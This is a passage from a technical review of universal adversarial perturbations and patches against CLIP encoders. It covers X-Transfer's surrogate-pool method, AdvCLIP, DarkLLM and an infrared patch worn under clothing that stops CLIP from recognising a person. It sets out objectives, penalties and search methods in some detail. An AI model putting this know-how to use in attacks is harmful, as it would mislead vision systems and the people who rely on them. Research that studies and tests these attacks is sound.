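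The missing experiment would take little compute. The patterns are public, and the image embeddings don't depend on the prompt, so an experimenter would need to compute the clean and attacked embeddings only once. Testing 13 templates on ImageNet's 1,000 class names would mean encoding 13,000 short texts, far fewer than the number of images in a typical test. The experimenter would also need to measure clean accuracy for each template, because a template that makes CLIP worse on clean images could otherwise look like a successful defence.

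### Targeted patterns and the length of the list

Huang and colleagues used ten target texts, six from earlier papers and four of their own. For each dataset, they added the target to the class list as one extra name and put it in the same template as the other names. The attack succeeded if the target scored higher than every real class name.

The figures below are averages over the ten targets and the nine unseen encoders, again with the pool of 64 surrogates. Guessing has little effect on these figures, because the target is never the right answer and the success rate can reach 100%.

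| Dataset | Real class names | Original pictures | Images assigned to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32 | 100.0% |
| STL10 | 10 | 96 × 96 | 92.7% |
| GTSRB | 43 | mostly small crops | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32 × 32 | 99.8% |
| Food101 | 101 | larger photographs | 79.6% |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | larger photographs | 54.5% |
| SUN397 | 397 | larger photographs | 60.4% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | larger photographs | 57.2% |

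A longer list of class names should make a targeted attack harder, because the target's similarity to the image has to exceed the highest similarity among more wrong names. But that highest similarity rises slowly as the list grows. If the wrong names' similarities to an attacked image followed a bell curve, the highest of 10 would typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the highest of 100 about 2.5 and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2.

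Factors other than list length also affect the success rate. CIFAR-100 and Food101 have almost the same number of names, yet their success rates differ by 20 points. Stanford Cars has a fifth as many names as ImageNet and a slightly lower success rate. The three datasets with the smallest images again have the highest success rates, but none of them has a long list, so the table can't fully separate the effects of image size and list length.

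STL10 and ImageNet are more useful to compare because their photographs come from the same collection. The attack sends 92.7% of STL10 images to the target with ten class names, and 57.2% of ImageNet images with 1,000. This suggests that the length of the list matters, although STL10's lower resolution probably helps the attacker too. The ImageNet names are also more specific. "Kuvasz" may match a photograph of that breed more closely than "dog" does, which would raise the score that the target has to beat, even on a short list. Specific names such as "Bentley Arnage Sedan 2009" could also explain the low rate on Stanford Cars.

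An experimenter could separate these effects by keeping the ImageNet photographs and varying only the list of names. For each image, CLIP would choose among the correct name, the target, and 9, 99 or 999 wrong names drawn at random. Repeating the test with broader names, such as "dog" for every breed, would show how much the specificity of the names matters.

The STL10 result also shows how much one extra name in the class list can affect accuracy. If 92.7% of the images go to the target, CLIP can label at most 7.3% correctly, compared with roughly 42% under the untargeted pattern. But that list includes the target. Without it, every image has to go to one of the ten real classes, and some would return to the right one. Huang and colleagues don't report accuracy for targeted patterns on the original lists, so it is unclear how much damage these patterns do when the user's list doesn't include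 the attacker's text.

These tests also provide some indirect evidence about prompts. Huang and colleagues write their objective with the attacker's description alone as the target, but the tests put that description inside a dataset template. OpenAI's template for Food101 ends with "a type of food", so one target there would be "a photo of a great white shark flying over a bridge, a type of food". The classifier still chooses the target for 79.6% of the Food101 images. This suggests that a targeted pattern can still work after a fairly strange change of wording, though only in a test where the attacker's description is one of the options.

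## Can the attacker succeed without the victim's encoder?

An attacker can succeed without the victim's encoder if they have enough other CLIP encoders to use as surrogates during optimisation. Huang and colleagues raised the plain objective's average success rate from 48.4% with one surrogate to 75.6% with a pool of 64, none of which was a victim. Most of the improvement seems to come from having a varied pool, and little from X-Transfer's rule for choosing among the encoders.

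### Why a pattern weakens on another encoder

A universal perturbation exploits weaknesses that let it shift its surrogate's embeddings. Most CLIP encoders share some of these weaknesses, but others are specific to the surrogate because of its architecture, training images or random initial weights. Averaging over 1,024 images cancels the details of individual photographs but not the weaknesses specific to the surrogate, because every step uses the same surrogate.

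Architecture makes a large difference. A convolutional encoder, such as a ResNet, slides small filters over the image and combines their outputs into larger shapes layer by layer. A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the image into squares and relates every square to every other from the first layer. (In the name ViT-L/14, L stands for a large network and 14 is the width of each square in pixels. B is a size smaller than L, while H and bigG are larger.)

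Huang and colleagues tested patterns made with single surrogates and found that patterns from convolutional encoders did poorly against vision transformers, while patterns from vision transformers also worked against convolutional encoders. The specialised attacks show the same imbalance. As with C-PGC, ETU's success rate roughly halved, to 25.2%, when its surrogate was a ResNet instead of a ViT-B/16. Seven of the nine victims are vision transformers, so a pattern that fails on them has a low average success rate.

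In retrieval tests, HRA's image pattern, made on a ViT-B/16, succeeded about twice as often on ResNets as on other vision transformers, even though the transformers are more similar to the ViT-B/16. The ResNets may be easier to fool, and Huang and colleagues also describe vision transformers as generally more robust.

Training data may contribute too. The ResNets in X-Transfer's smallest pool were trained on roughly 12 or 15 million captioned images, while the pool's vision transformers were trained on hundreds of millions or billions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI trained both of C-PGC's surrogates on the same data.

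Vision transformers also differ in how well perturbations made on them transfer. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) attacks the heat maps that show which parts of an image mattered to CLIP, without changing the predicted label. Its perturbations transferred to other encoders more broadly when made on ViT-B/32 than on ViT-L/14. Huang and colleagues likewise found that perturbations made on ViT-B surrogates transferred relatively well. Their own single surrogate seems to have been a ViT-L/14, so a better choice might have beaten 48.4%.

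### How X-Transfer chooses its surrogates

X-Transfer keeps a pool of $N$ surrogate encoders and uses only $k$ of them at a time, always a quarter of the pool in the main experiments. Running all of them at every step and averaging their losses would be more straightforward, but the computation would grow with each encoder added.

Huang and colleagues treat the choice of encoder as a multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler facing slot machines with unknown payouts must divide money between machines that have paid well and machines that might pay better. Each encoder is a machine, and its payout is high when the current pattern fails to fool it. The payouts keep changing because the pattern changes.

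Each encoder $i$ gets the score

$$\text{score}_i = R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $R_i$ is a running average of its recent losses, $n_i$ is the number of times the algorithm has chosen it, and $n$ is the total number of choices so far. For an untargeted pattern, the loss is the cosine similarity between clean and attacked embeddings, so a high $R_i$ means that the encoder still resists. The square root is a bonus for encoders that the algorithm has rarely chosen. This formula is a standard one, called the upper confidence bound.

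X-Transfer builds the selection into the basic loop described earlier. For each batch of images, it does the following:

1. Compute the score of every encoder in the pool, and select the $k$ encoders with the highest scores.
2. Compute the loss $L_i$ of each selected encoder on the batch.
3. Update the running average of each selected encoder, $R_i \leftarrow (1-m)R_i + mL_i$, and add 1 to its count. The weight $m$ sets how fast old losses fade.
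4. Average the $k$ losses, and use that average for the usual sign step and clipping.

Encoders that aren't selected keep their old averages, which become less accurate as the pattern changes. The bonus therefore ensures that every encoder is eventually measured again.

Suppose the pool holds three encoders, the algorithm picks one at a time, and it has made 60 choices so far. This example uses invented losses and counts, with $m = 0.1$.

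| Encoder | Running loss | Times chosen | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.350 | 10 | 0.905 | **1.255** |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.550 | 20 | 0.640 | 1.190 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.700 | 30 | 0.522 | 1.222 |

The algorithm picks the ResNet50 because it has used that model so rarely, even though the pattern already fools it best. If the new loss is 0.30, the running loss becomes 0.9 × 0.350 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.345 and the count becomes 11. The ResNet50's score drops to 1.210 and ViT-L/14's rises slightly to 1.224, so the algorithm picks ViT-L/14 next. With $k = 2$, it would have used both models in the first step.

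The method combines losses instead of embeddings because embeddings from different encoders can have different lengths. The cosine is an imperfect measure of an encoder's resistance, since a drop to 0.5 might change most of one encoder's labels but few of another's.

For targeted patterns, high similarity to the attacker's text means the attack succeeded, so the score needs the opposite sign to favour encoders that still resist. Huang and colleagues say they want to favour such encoders, but their description uses the loss as the reward for both targeted and untargeted patterns.

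### What a larger pool adds

Huang and colleagues ran the attack with three pool sizes. The table shows average success rates over the same victims and datasets as before.

| Encoders in the pool | Used at each step | Untargeted classification | Finding the right caption | Finding the right image | Targeted classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48.4% | 42.3% | 34.5% | not reported |
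| 16 | 4 | 69.2% | 63.7% | 58.8% | 75.8% |
| 32 | 8 | 73.6% | 70.1% | 65.7% | 79.7% |
| 64 | 16 | 75.6% | 71.8% | 65.8% | 80.4% |

In untargeted classification, going from one encoder to 16 adds 20.8 points, or about 5 per doubling. Doubling again to 32 adds 4.4 points, and the last doubling adds 2.0. In image retrieval, the last doubling adds almost nothing.

A simple model produces the same kind of slowdown. Suppose each surrogate's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1, which also works on victims, and a private part of length 2. If the private parts are perpendicular to the shared part and to each other, averaging over $N$ surrogates shrinks them to a combined length of $2/\sqrt{N}$. The cosine between the average gradient and the shared part is then

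$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+4/N}},$$

which is 0.45 for one surrogate, 0.89 for 16, 0.94 for 32 and 0.97 for 64. Once most of the private part has gone, more surrogates have little left to remove.

Some encoders in the pools are closely related, so a pool's size overstates its variety. The pool of 32 contains three pairs of vision transformers that seem to be snapshots of the same training runs after 31 and 32 passes through the data. The pool of 64 also has three versions of one large convolutional network. The larger pools contain a higher share of vision transformers, and the largest adds bigger models such as ViT-H/14, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the number of encoders.

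The attack could still remove more accuracy, since the ceiling set by guessing is about 96% on average. The perturbation cap of 12/255 may be limiting it. With a Euclidean size penalty instead of the cap, the three pools reached 74.0%, 82.9% and 89.7%. However, Huang and colleagues also weakened the penalty for the larger pools, so some of the rise across pools probably comes from stronger perturbations.

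Attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image also work better with more surrogates. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) attacks AI agents that are supposed to respect price limits. It reports success rates against GPT-4o of about 13% with one surrogate model, 16% with another, and 41% with both. Adding more models raised the rate only to 45%.

A better method can make up for having fewer surrogates. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) describes another per-image attack on multimodal chatbots, which succeeded 81.4% of the time with three surrogates and 60.0% with one. FOA-Attack, an older method, succeeded 46.2% of the time with three.

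### How much the selection rule matters

The selection rule matters much less than the pool. Huang and colleagues compared three rules with the pool of 16:

| How the attack chooses encoders | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| One fixed encoder (no pool) | 48.4% |
| At random from 16 | 66.9% |
| ε-greedy from 16 | 69.0% |
| Upper confidence bound from 16 | 69.2% |

The ε-greedy rule chooses at random half the time and otherwise takes the encoders with the highest recent losses. (The ε here is a probability and has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.)

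Choosing encoders at random accounts for 18.5 of the 20.8 points that the full method gains over a single encoder. Preferring encoders that are hard to fool adds roughly 2 points, and replacing ε-greedy with the bandit formula adds 0.2. Huang and colleagues report one figure per selection rule and no measure of variation between runs, so the 0.2-point difference is weak evidence that the bandit formula is better.

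The X-Transfer paper concludes that the reward (the preference for hard encoders) is "the primary driver" of the attack's success. Its results don't support this, because the preference helps about half as much as enlarging the pool from 16 encoders to 32. The preference could matter more in a larger pool with many easy or redundant encoders, but the paper reports its effect only for a pool of 16.

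The formula helps explain the small effect because it spreads choices widely across the encoders. Choosing four encoders at each of about 1,250 steps gives 5,000 choices, or 312 per encoder on average. An encoder chosen 312 times has a bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln 5000/312} \approx 0.23$ at the end of the run. An encoder whose running loss is 0.1 lower needs a bonus of 0.33 to reach the same score, which corresponds to about 150 choices. So the algorithm would still use a noticeably easier encoder about half as often as an average one.

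The number of encoders used at each step also matters little. When Huang and colleagues fixed the set in advance and used every member at every step, they got the best result with all 16 encoders. X-Transfer did about as well by selecting one of the 16 at each step, with a small fraction of the computation. Each encoder still shapes the pattern in about 78 steps on average. The other encoders don't reinforce a quirk of one encoder, so the averaging happens over the whole run instead of within each step.

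A pool of surrogate encoders doesn't help every objective, since using the same 16 encoders didn't improve attacks with ETU's loss. Varied surrogates help only if the attack can find a direction they share.

The algorithm's choices from the pool of 64 encoders hint at which ones are useful. Most of the ten encoders it chose most often were vision transformers, including versions of ViT-H/14. ViT-L/14 was the most frequently chosen architecture overall, probably because the pool contains so many versions of it, but only two were in the top ten. The top ten were trained on several different datasets, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that varied training data matters. This inference is weak because the algorithm scores encoders on resistance, not variety. A better test would compare pools of equal size, one with varied training data and one without.

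### How different the victims are from the pool

The test meets Huang and colleagues' strict black-box definition, and the pools also leave out the encoders inside the chatbots that they attack. But many of the nine victims have close relatives in the pools:

| Victim | Victim's training data | Close relatives in the pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ResNet50 and ResNet101 | WebImageText | Same architectures, other data |
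| OpenAI's ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 | WebImageText | Same architectures, other data |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | A larger SigLIP model, same data |
| EVA02-E/14 | LAION2B | EVA02-E/14-plus, same data |
| CLIPA ViT-H/14 | DataComp | Smaller and larger CLIPA models, same data |
| MetaCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | MetaCLIP | Four smaller MetaCLIP models, same data |

(WebImageText is OpenAI's name for its own collection. SigLIP, EVA and CLIPA are variants of CLIP with different training methods.)

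Every victim therefore shares either its architecture or its training data with some surrogate. EVA02-E/14 is the clearest case, because the pool contains a "plus" version of it. This overlap is realistic, since attackers can download the same public models, but it makes the test easier than attacking an encoder that a company designed and trained entirely by itself.

The closest relatives can't explain most of the attack's success. The pool of 16 has no MetaCLIP model, no SigLIP model and no EVA02-E/14-plus, but an attack using it still removes 69.2% of accuracy. Those relatives account for at most the 6.4 points that the pool of 64 adds.

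Shared training data doesn't seem essential either. *DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested X-Transfer's 16-encoder pattern on four CLIP encoders, apparently OpenAI's ResNet101, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. The pattern removed 76.5% of accuracy on average over seven datasets. On the same datasets, Huang and colleagues measured an average of 71.9% for all nine victims. If the two sets of measurements are comparable, the other five victims average only about 68%, although four of them were trained on collections that public models also use. Those four include some very large encoders, which may be harder to attack for other reasons.

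The attack has a clearer limit outside the CLIP family. Sun and colleagues also tested X-Transfer's pattern on SAM2, a model that outlines objects and was not trained by matching images with captions. The success rate was between 2.2% and 5.1% on three datasets. The task also differs from CLIP's, because the user draws a box around the object, which gives SAM2 its location even if the pattern disturbs the encoder.

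*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* reports a preliminary test of a per-image attack across image encoders that work with text. The attack's success rate fell from 82% on CLIP's ViT-L/14 to 52% on EVA-CLIP-8B, 45% on a SigLIP model and 39% on InternViT-6B. The paper describes these figures as indicative rather than definitive.

*TransferBench* (Brau et al., 2025) tested attacks built on groups of surrogates against ordinary image classifiers. It compared them in 17 settings, including varied pairings of surrogates with victims and some victims hardened against attack. Existing methods failed to transfer to the more challenging settings.

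A stricter test would remove whole families of models from the surrogate pool. An experimenter could drop every model trained with SigLIP's method or on WebLI and then attack the SigLIP encoder, or drop every vision transformer and then attack the vision transformers. The difference in attack success between the reduced and full pools would show how much the attacker depends on models related to the victim.

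### Later tests and newer attacks

Sun and colleagues' measurements are the closest thing to a replication so far, though not an independent one, because Xingjun Ma co-wrote both papers. They confirm the main pattern. X-Transfer removed 53.0% of accuracy without its pool strategy and 76.5% with 16 encoders, compared with 64.0% for C-PGC and 63.9% for ETU. The 16-encoder version's true lead over C-PGC and ETU is probably larger, because the four victims seem to include OpenAI's ViT-B/16, which both of those attacks used as their surrogate.

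DarkLLM is a newer universal attack. A small language model turns an instruction, such as a request to make a vision-language model fail, into a vector, and a generator decodes the vector into a pattern. For the attack on CLIP, training uses the same cosine objective as X-Transfer, with a different surrogate encoder on each GPU.

DarkLLM tied with X-Transfer at 76.5% in classification and did better at making CLIP miss the right caption, 62.9% against 59.7%. The comparison uses X-Transfer's pool of 16 surrogates rather than 64, so it doesn't show that DarkLLM is the strongest universal attack on CLIP. The tie is further evidence about surrogate selection, because the description of DarkLLM's training mentions no bandit score. Its varied set of surrogates still beat every individual surrogate that Sun and colleagues tried.

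They also trained a version to attack both CLIP and SAM2 with one pattern. Its success rate on SAM2 was 19% to 31%, far above X-Transfer's, but on CLIP it removed only 50.5% of ImageNet accuracy, compared with 63.4% for X-Transfer. Making the pattern also work on a model less similar to CLIP, within the same budget, seems to weaken it against CLIP.

An attacker may not need a pool of surrogates when the victim is an ordinary classifier. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* uses CLIP as its only surrogate and reports targeted success rates of up to 85% on ImageNet and over 99% on CIFAR-10, without querying the victims. These are best cases, and the method also uses the random image distortions described earlier, which may partly substitute for extra surrogates.

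Other universal attacks from 2026 have different targets. *LAMP* (2026) learns a small set of patterns for chatbots that receive several images at once, and *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) attacks commercial chatbots. No attack seems to have beaten X-Transfer's 75.6% on the same nine encoders at the same budget, and no independent group seems to have repeated the measurement.

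## How well does a universal patch work, and how large must it be?

A universal patch can lower a CLIP classifier's accuracy to chance, but the published results don't establish how large the patch has to be. Patches limited to about 3% of the image have come close to this only against the encoder they were optimised on. One patch lowered accuracy to chance on nine encoders that weren't used to optimise it, but it may cover most of the image.

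### Replacing pixels instead of adding to them

Huang and colleagues write the patched image as

$$x' = m\odot\Delta + (1-m)\odot x,$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $\Delta$ is the pattern and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The mask $m$ holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel and applies it to all three colours. If a pixel's red value is 120 in the photograph and 240 in the pattern, a mask value of 1 gives 240, a value of 0 leaves 120, and a value of 0.25 gives 150.

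Patches suit printed attacks because an attacker can print one, stick it on an object and wait for the victim to photograph it. To use a perturbation, the attacker has to alter the image file after the camera has produced it. A patch's strong contrasts should also survive printing and photography better than a perturbation's change of 12 levels out of 255.

A mask describes an opaque sticker only if all its values are zero or one. Zhou and colleagues use such a mask in AdvCLIP and fix it in the bottom right corner of the image, where they expect people to overlook it. Huang and colleagues optimise the mask along with the pattern, and its values can fall between zero and one.

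### A small patch for a known encoder

AdvCLIP trains a generator that turns fixed noise into a patch. As described earlier, the attacker has the public encoder but doesn't know the victim's task. The generator minimises a sum of four losses:

$$L = 10\,L_{\text{embedding}} + 5\,L_{\text{neighbours}} + L_{\text{size}} + L_{\text{realism}}.$$

The first term pushes the patched image's embedding away from those of the clean image and its caption. The third penalises the Euclidean size of the change. The fourth rewards the generator for fooling a second network that classifies images as patched or clean.

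The neighbour term is the novelty. Zhou and colleagues argue that an image can leave its own class among the images and still lie closest to its old caption, so they also try to scramble which images lie near each other. For images $i$ and $j$, they define

$$p_{i|j} = \frac{2-(d_{ij}-\rho_j)}{\sum_{k\ne j}\big(2-(d_{jk}-\rho_j)\big)},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the cosine distance between the two embeddings and $\rho_j$ is the distance from $j$ to its nearest neighbour. They treat $p_{i|j}$ as the probability that $i$ is a neighbour of $j$. The attack maximises the cross-entropy between these probabilities for the clean images and for the patched ones. A similar term compares the patched images with the captions.

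For example, a photo of a dog might lie at distances of 0.2 from another dog, 0.5 from a cat and 0.8 from a ship. The formula gives neighbour probabilities of 39%, 33% and 27%. If the patch reverses the order, they become 27%, 33% and 39%, but the cross-entropy rises only from 1.09 to 1.13. This neighbour term therefore gives the generator a weak signal, which may be why it needs a weight of 5. Still, in retrieval tests on ResNet50, Zhou and colleagues found that using the embedding term alone produced weak attacks and that the two terms together worked best.

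AdvCLIP also varied the size limit in these tests and settled on the 0.03 described earlier, which gives a high success rate with a fairly small patch. At that size, its attack was much stronger than earlier ones. It lowered ResNet50's retrieval score by 67 points on Pascal-Sentence, a small captioned dataset, with images as queries. A patch method from 2017 lowered the score by 30 points, and the universal perturbation of 2016 lowered it by 8.

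Zhou and colleagues optimised the patches on two captioned collections, NUS-WIDE and XmediaNet. For classification, they trained a new final layer on CLIP's embeddings instead of using written class names. The table shows the share of clean accuracy that each patch removed, calculated from their figures.

| Encoder | ImageNet, NUS-WIDE patch | ImageNet, XmediaNet patch | STL10, NUS-WIDE patch | STL10, XmediaNet patch |
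|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 92.6% | 85.4% | 68.6% | 71.0% |
| ResNet101 | 52.8% | 52.8% | 12.4% | 36.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | 95.3% | 95.1% | 77.0% | 78.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.7% | 72.2% | 98.0% | 21.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | 88.0% | 90.9% | 50.6% | 49.5% |

These are high rates for a patch in one corner, but they vary widely. On ViT-B/16, switching the surrogate dataset from NUS-WIDE to XmediaNet cut the success rate on STL10 from 98.0% to 21.1%. X-Transfer's perturbations depended far less on the surrogate images. The clean accuracies are also a little suspect. Judging by the published figures, ResNet101 classified 84% of clean ImageNet images correctly in one set of tests and 94% in the other. The choice of patch can't affect clean accuracy, so the classifiers or the test images must have differed.

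The STL10 result for ViT-B/16 is also odd because accuracy fell to about 2%, well below the 10% that guessing would give if the ten classes were equally common. If they were, the model's answers still depended on the photographs, so the patch must have been moving images out of their own classes without erasing their content.

In the NUS-WIDE results from Zhou and colleagues' retrieval tests, the patch lowered ViT-B/16's score by 65 points, ResNet50's by 48, ViT-B/32's by 39 and ViT-L/14's by 27, averaged over four datasets and both directions of retrieval. Zhou and colleagues conclude from their tests that vision transformers are more vulnerable than ResNets, but these results support that only for ViT-B/16.

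They also tried three defences. Adding random noise to the images considerably lowered the model's own retrieval accuracy but only slightly weakened the attack. Pruning, which removes some of the network's weights, failed to stop the attack at a level that preserved normal accuracy. The third defence trained the downstream model on noisy examples along with the original ones. Across the four encoders they tested this way, retrieval scores fell by an average of 45.4 points without the training and 46.8 with it. The lack of improvement is unsurprising because, in their setting, the user trains only a final layer and the encoder keeps producing the same corrupted embeddings.

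### Why AdvCLIP scores 3% in another test

In Huang and colleagues' comparison on nine encoders, AdvCLIP removed 3.1% of clean accuracy with a ViT-B/16 patch and 2.8% with a ResNet101 patch, the smallest reductions of any attack they tested.

Access may explain the difference, since Zhou and colleagues always attacked the encoder on which they had optimised the patch. But the nine-encoder averages may also include the surrogate, as with C-PGC, because OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and ResNet101 are both among the victims. If they do, the ViT-B/16 patch can't have removed more than about 22.5% of its own encoder's ImageNet accuracy (nine times the 2.5% average), unless it raised accuracy on some of the other eight.

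| Dataset | ViT-B/16 in AdvCLIP's own test | Average over nine encoders | Most that this average allows on ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.7% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| GTSRB | 95.1% | 11.6% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| STL10 | 98.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% |

So either Huang and colleagues left the surrogate out of the average or AdvCLIP's patch failed on its own encoder in their test. Poor transfer would explain the low scores in the first case, but failure on the patch's own encoder must have another cause.

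The surrogate dataset can't explain the difference between the two groups' results, because both used patches trained on NUS-WIDE. The type of classifier could matter. The classifiers Zhou and colleagues attacked had a trained final layer, while Huang and colleagues compared image embeddings with the embeddings of written class names. A trained layer can use directions in the embedding that class names hardly use, and a patch may disturb those directions most.

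Patch size and position could matter too, since a patch pasted at the wrong scale would lose much of its effect. Huang and colleagues name the surrogate encoder and dataset for each AdvCLIP patch but don't report the area it covered in their test. Testing the same patch on ViT-B/16 with both kinds of classifier would show which explanation is right.

However, the relevant figure for an attacker who doesn't have the victim's encoder is 3%. A plain grey square in the same corner might be nearly as effective, and neither group reports that control.

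### A larger pool or a larger patch?

X-Transfer's patches do much better on the same nine encoders. Huang and colleagues optimise the mask and the pattern together by minimising

$$L_{\text{untargeted}} + \alpha\,\|m\|_1 + \beta\big(\mathrm{TV}(m)+\mathrm{TV}(\Delta)\big).$$

Here $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of all the mask values, so it grows with the area covered. TV is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. With β set to 70, the last term favours smooth masks and patterns.

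Such a penalty is only a soft limit, and Huang and colleagues weakened it each time they enlarged the pool of surrogates. They did the same with $c\,\|\delta\|_2$, the penalty on the perturbation's length in the Euclidean version of their attack.

| Encoders in the pool | Patch penalty α | Patch | Euclidean penalty c | Euclidean version | Cap of 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 49.9% | 0.025 | 74.0% | 69.2% |
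| 32 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.9% | 0.020 | 82.9% | 73.6% |
| 64 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 96.0% | 0.015 | 89.7% | 75.6% |

Huang and colleagues take the rising success rates as further evidence that more surrogates help. Only the last column tests this fairly, because the cap keeps the size limit fixed. Going from 32 to 64 encoders adds 2.0 points under the cap, compared with 40.1 for the patch.

A little arithmetic shows why the change in α could be responsible. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 mask values, so an opaque patch over the whole image has a penalty of 50,176α. This table gives the penalty for smaller areas as well:

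| Patch penalty α | 3% of the image | 10% | 50% | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Without a patch, the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked embeddings is 1. With the strongest penalty, covering the whole image improves the objective only if the cosine falls below −0.51, which would be extreme. With the middle penalty, the cosine has to fall to about zero. With the weakest, it only has to fall below 0.50, which covering the whole image could plausibly achieve. The success rate jumps exactly where covering the whole image starts to improve the objective.

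This calculation assumes that the code sums the mask values as in the equation. It also ignores total variation, but including it would, if anything, favour a full cover, since a uniform mask has no edges and therefore zero total variation.

The results for individual datasets also look like those of a very large patch. On STL10, the success rate rises from 15.3% with 32 encoders to 89.7% with 64. The stronger patch reduces CLIP to chance accuracy and removes 100.0% of its success at finding the right caption for an MSCOCO photograph, so almost no information about the photographs seems to remain. It also reduces two encoders hardened against attack to roughly the same level, as blocking the whole image would.

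None of this proves that the patch covers the image. More surrogates may also have helped, and an optimised pattern could dominate an encoder's output while covering a modest area. Huang and colleagues report the success rates but not the areas, though the average mask value would largely answer the question. A cleaner experiment would compare the three pools at fixed areas of 3%, 10% and 25%, with a plain grey patch as a control.

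Even the average mask value would be ambiguous, because an opaque patch over 5% of the image has the same $\|m\|_1$ as a film over the entire image at 5% opacity. Such a film changes each pixel value by at most 13 levels out of 255, so it is a perturbation rather than a patch that an attacker could print as a sticker. Any reported area should therefore come with the share of mask values close to 1.

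The Euclidean results have the same weakness in a milder form. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation that uses the whole 12/255 cap everywhere has a length of 18.3. With the Euclidean penalty, lowering the cosine from 1 to 0 outweighs the penalty for any pattern shorter than 1/c, which is 40, 50 and 67 for the three pools. At those lengths, a pixel value typically changes by 26, 33 and 44 levels. These are upper bounds, and the actual patterns may be much shorter.

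Still, the optimiser was less constrained each time the pool grew. On ImageNet, the Euclidean version's success rate rose from 64.6% with the smallest pool to 88.5% with the largest, while the capped version's rose from 56.0% to 63.4%. The published figures are not enough to determine how much of the Euclidean version's larger gain came from stronger perturbations.

### A patch worn under a jacket

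The AdvCLIP and X-Transfer results above come from patches pasted digitally into image files. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* tests a universal patch on a real person, filmed with an infrared camera. The camera records heat instead of colour, so the patch works by being colder than the body. The person wears it on an inner garment under a jacket, which hides the patch from view but leaves it clearly visible in infrared.

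The patch is a five-by-five grid of cells with curved lines. The attacker chooses which cells to draw and how far each line bends, which takes about 85 numbers. A patch made of independent pixels would need thousands of numbers and might contain fine detail that blurs in a thermal image. Each side of the grid patch is a quarter of the target's height, so someone 1.75 metres tall needs a patch about 44 centimetres square, which covers a large part of the person though it may be a small part of the whole picture.

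The attacker can see the encoder's embeddings but not its weights or gradients. An evolutionary search keeps 50 candidate patches and improves them over 100 generations. It tests them under random changes of scale, angle, brightness and noise, and bends them the way cloth would bend. The main part of the objective rewards

$$r = \big\|(I-UU^\top)(z'-\mu)\big\|^2,$$

where $z'$ is the embedding of a patched image, $\mu$ is the average embedding of clean images of people, and the columns of $U$ are the main directions in which those embeddings vary. People differ in pose and size, and movement along those directions counts for nothing. The search scores only movement in other directions, away from anything that looks like normal variation among people.

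A second term, much like the one in AdvCLIP, disturbs the neighbourhood relations between images. This term seems to matter here, because removing it lowered the digital success rate on OpenAI's ViT-L/14 from 94.3% to 68.3%.

The digital tests used 300 infrared images of people and the 80 class names of MSCOCO. An attack succeeded if the model chose any name other than "person". This table compares the curved patch with the best of three other infrared patterns, including one that resembles a QR code. In each case, the search optimised the curved patch on the encoder under attack.

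| Encoder | Curved patch | Best other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 94.3% | 22.7% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 61.7% | 34.0% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 48.0% | 27.7% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | 34.3% | 20.7% |

The study includes the kind of control that the X-Transfer patches lack. On OpenAI's encoder, a patch with a random grid layout succeeded only 5.3% of the time, and a patch with straight lines succeeded 7.0% of the time. Most of the attack's success therefore comes from the shape of the lines rather than from covering part of the person's body.

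The paper also reports that optimising the pixels directly reached only 30.3%. This result reflects the search method more than the limits of pixel patches, because thousands of pixels could reproduce the curved grid exactly. An evolutionary search is unlikely to find such a pattern in about 5,000 attempts, but an attacker with access to gradients might. The search also seems to have missed better patches on MetaCLIP, since a patch optimised on OpenAI's encoder succeeded 51.2% of the time on MetaCLIP, against 34.3% for the patch optimised on MetaCLIP itself. Transfer from OpenAI's encoder to the other two encoders was weak, at about 14%.

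A patch's size relative to its target also seems to matter. New patches for other objects succeeded on 98.7% of dogs, 61.0% of cars and 56.0% of bicycles. The paper suggests that the rates were lower for cars and bicycles because a local patch leaves more of them in view.

For the physical test, the experimenters built the pattern from cold packs that stay at 24°C for ten hours. They filmed the wearer from several angles, at 6.2 to 11.0 metres indoors and 7.8 to 12.6 metres outdoors. The patch succeeded in 70.8% of frames indoors and 74.0% outdoors, though less often at the greatest distances. The experimenters suggest that the busier thermal background outdoors may have helped the attack.

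Losing about 20 points between the digital and physical tests is a good result for the attacker, but the sample is small. Each scene has 80 to 90 seconds of video at three frames per second, or roughly 250 frames, and neighbouring frames are too nearly identical to count as separate trials. The paper's physical results also include no error rate for the same person filmed without the patch, and some of the wrong labels might have occurred anyway.

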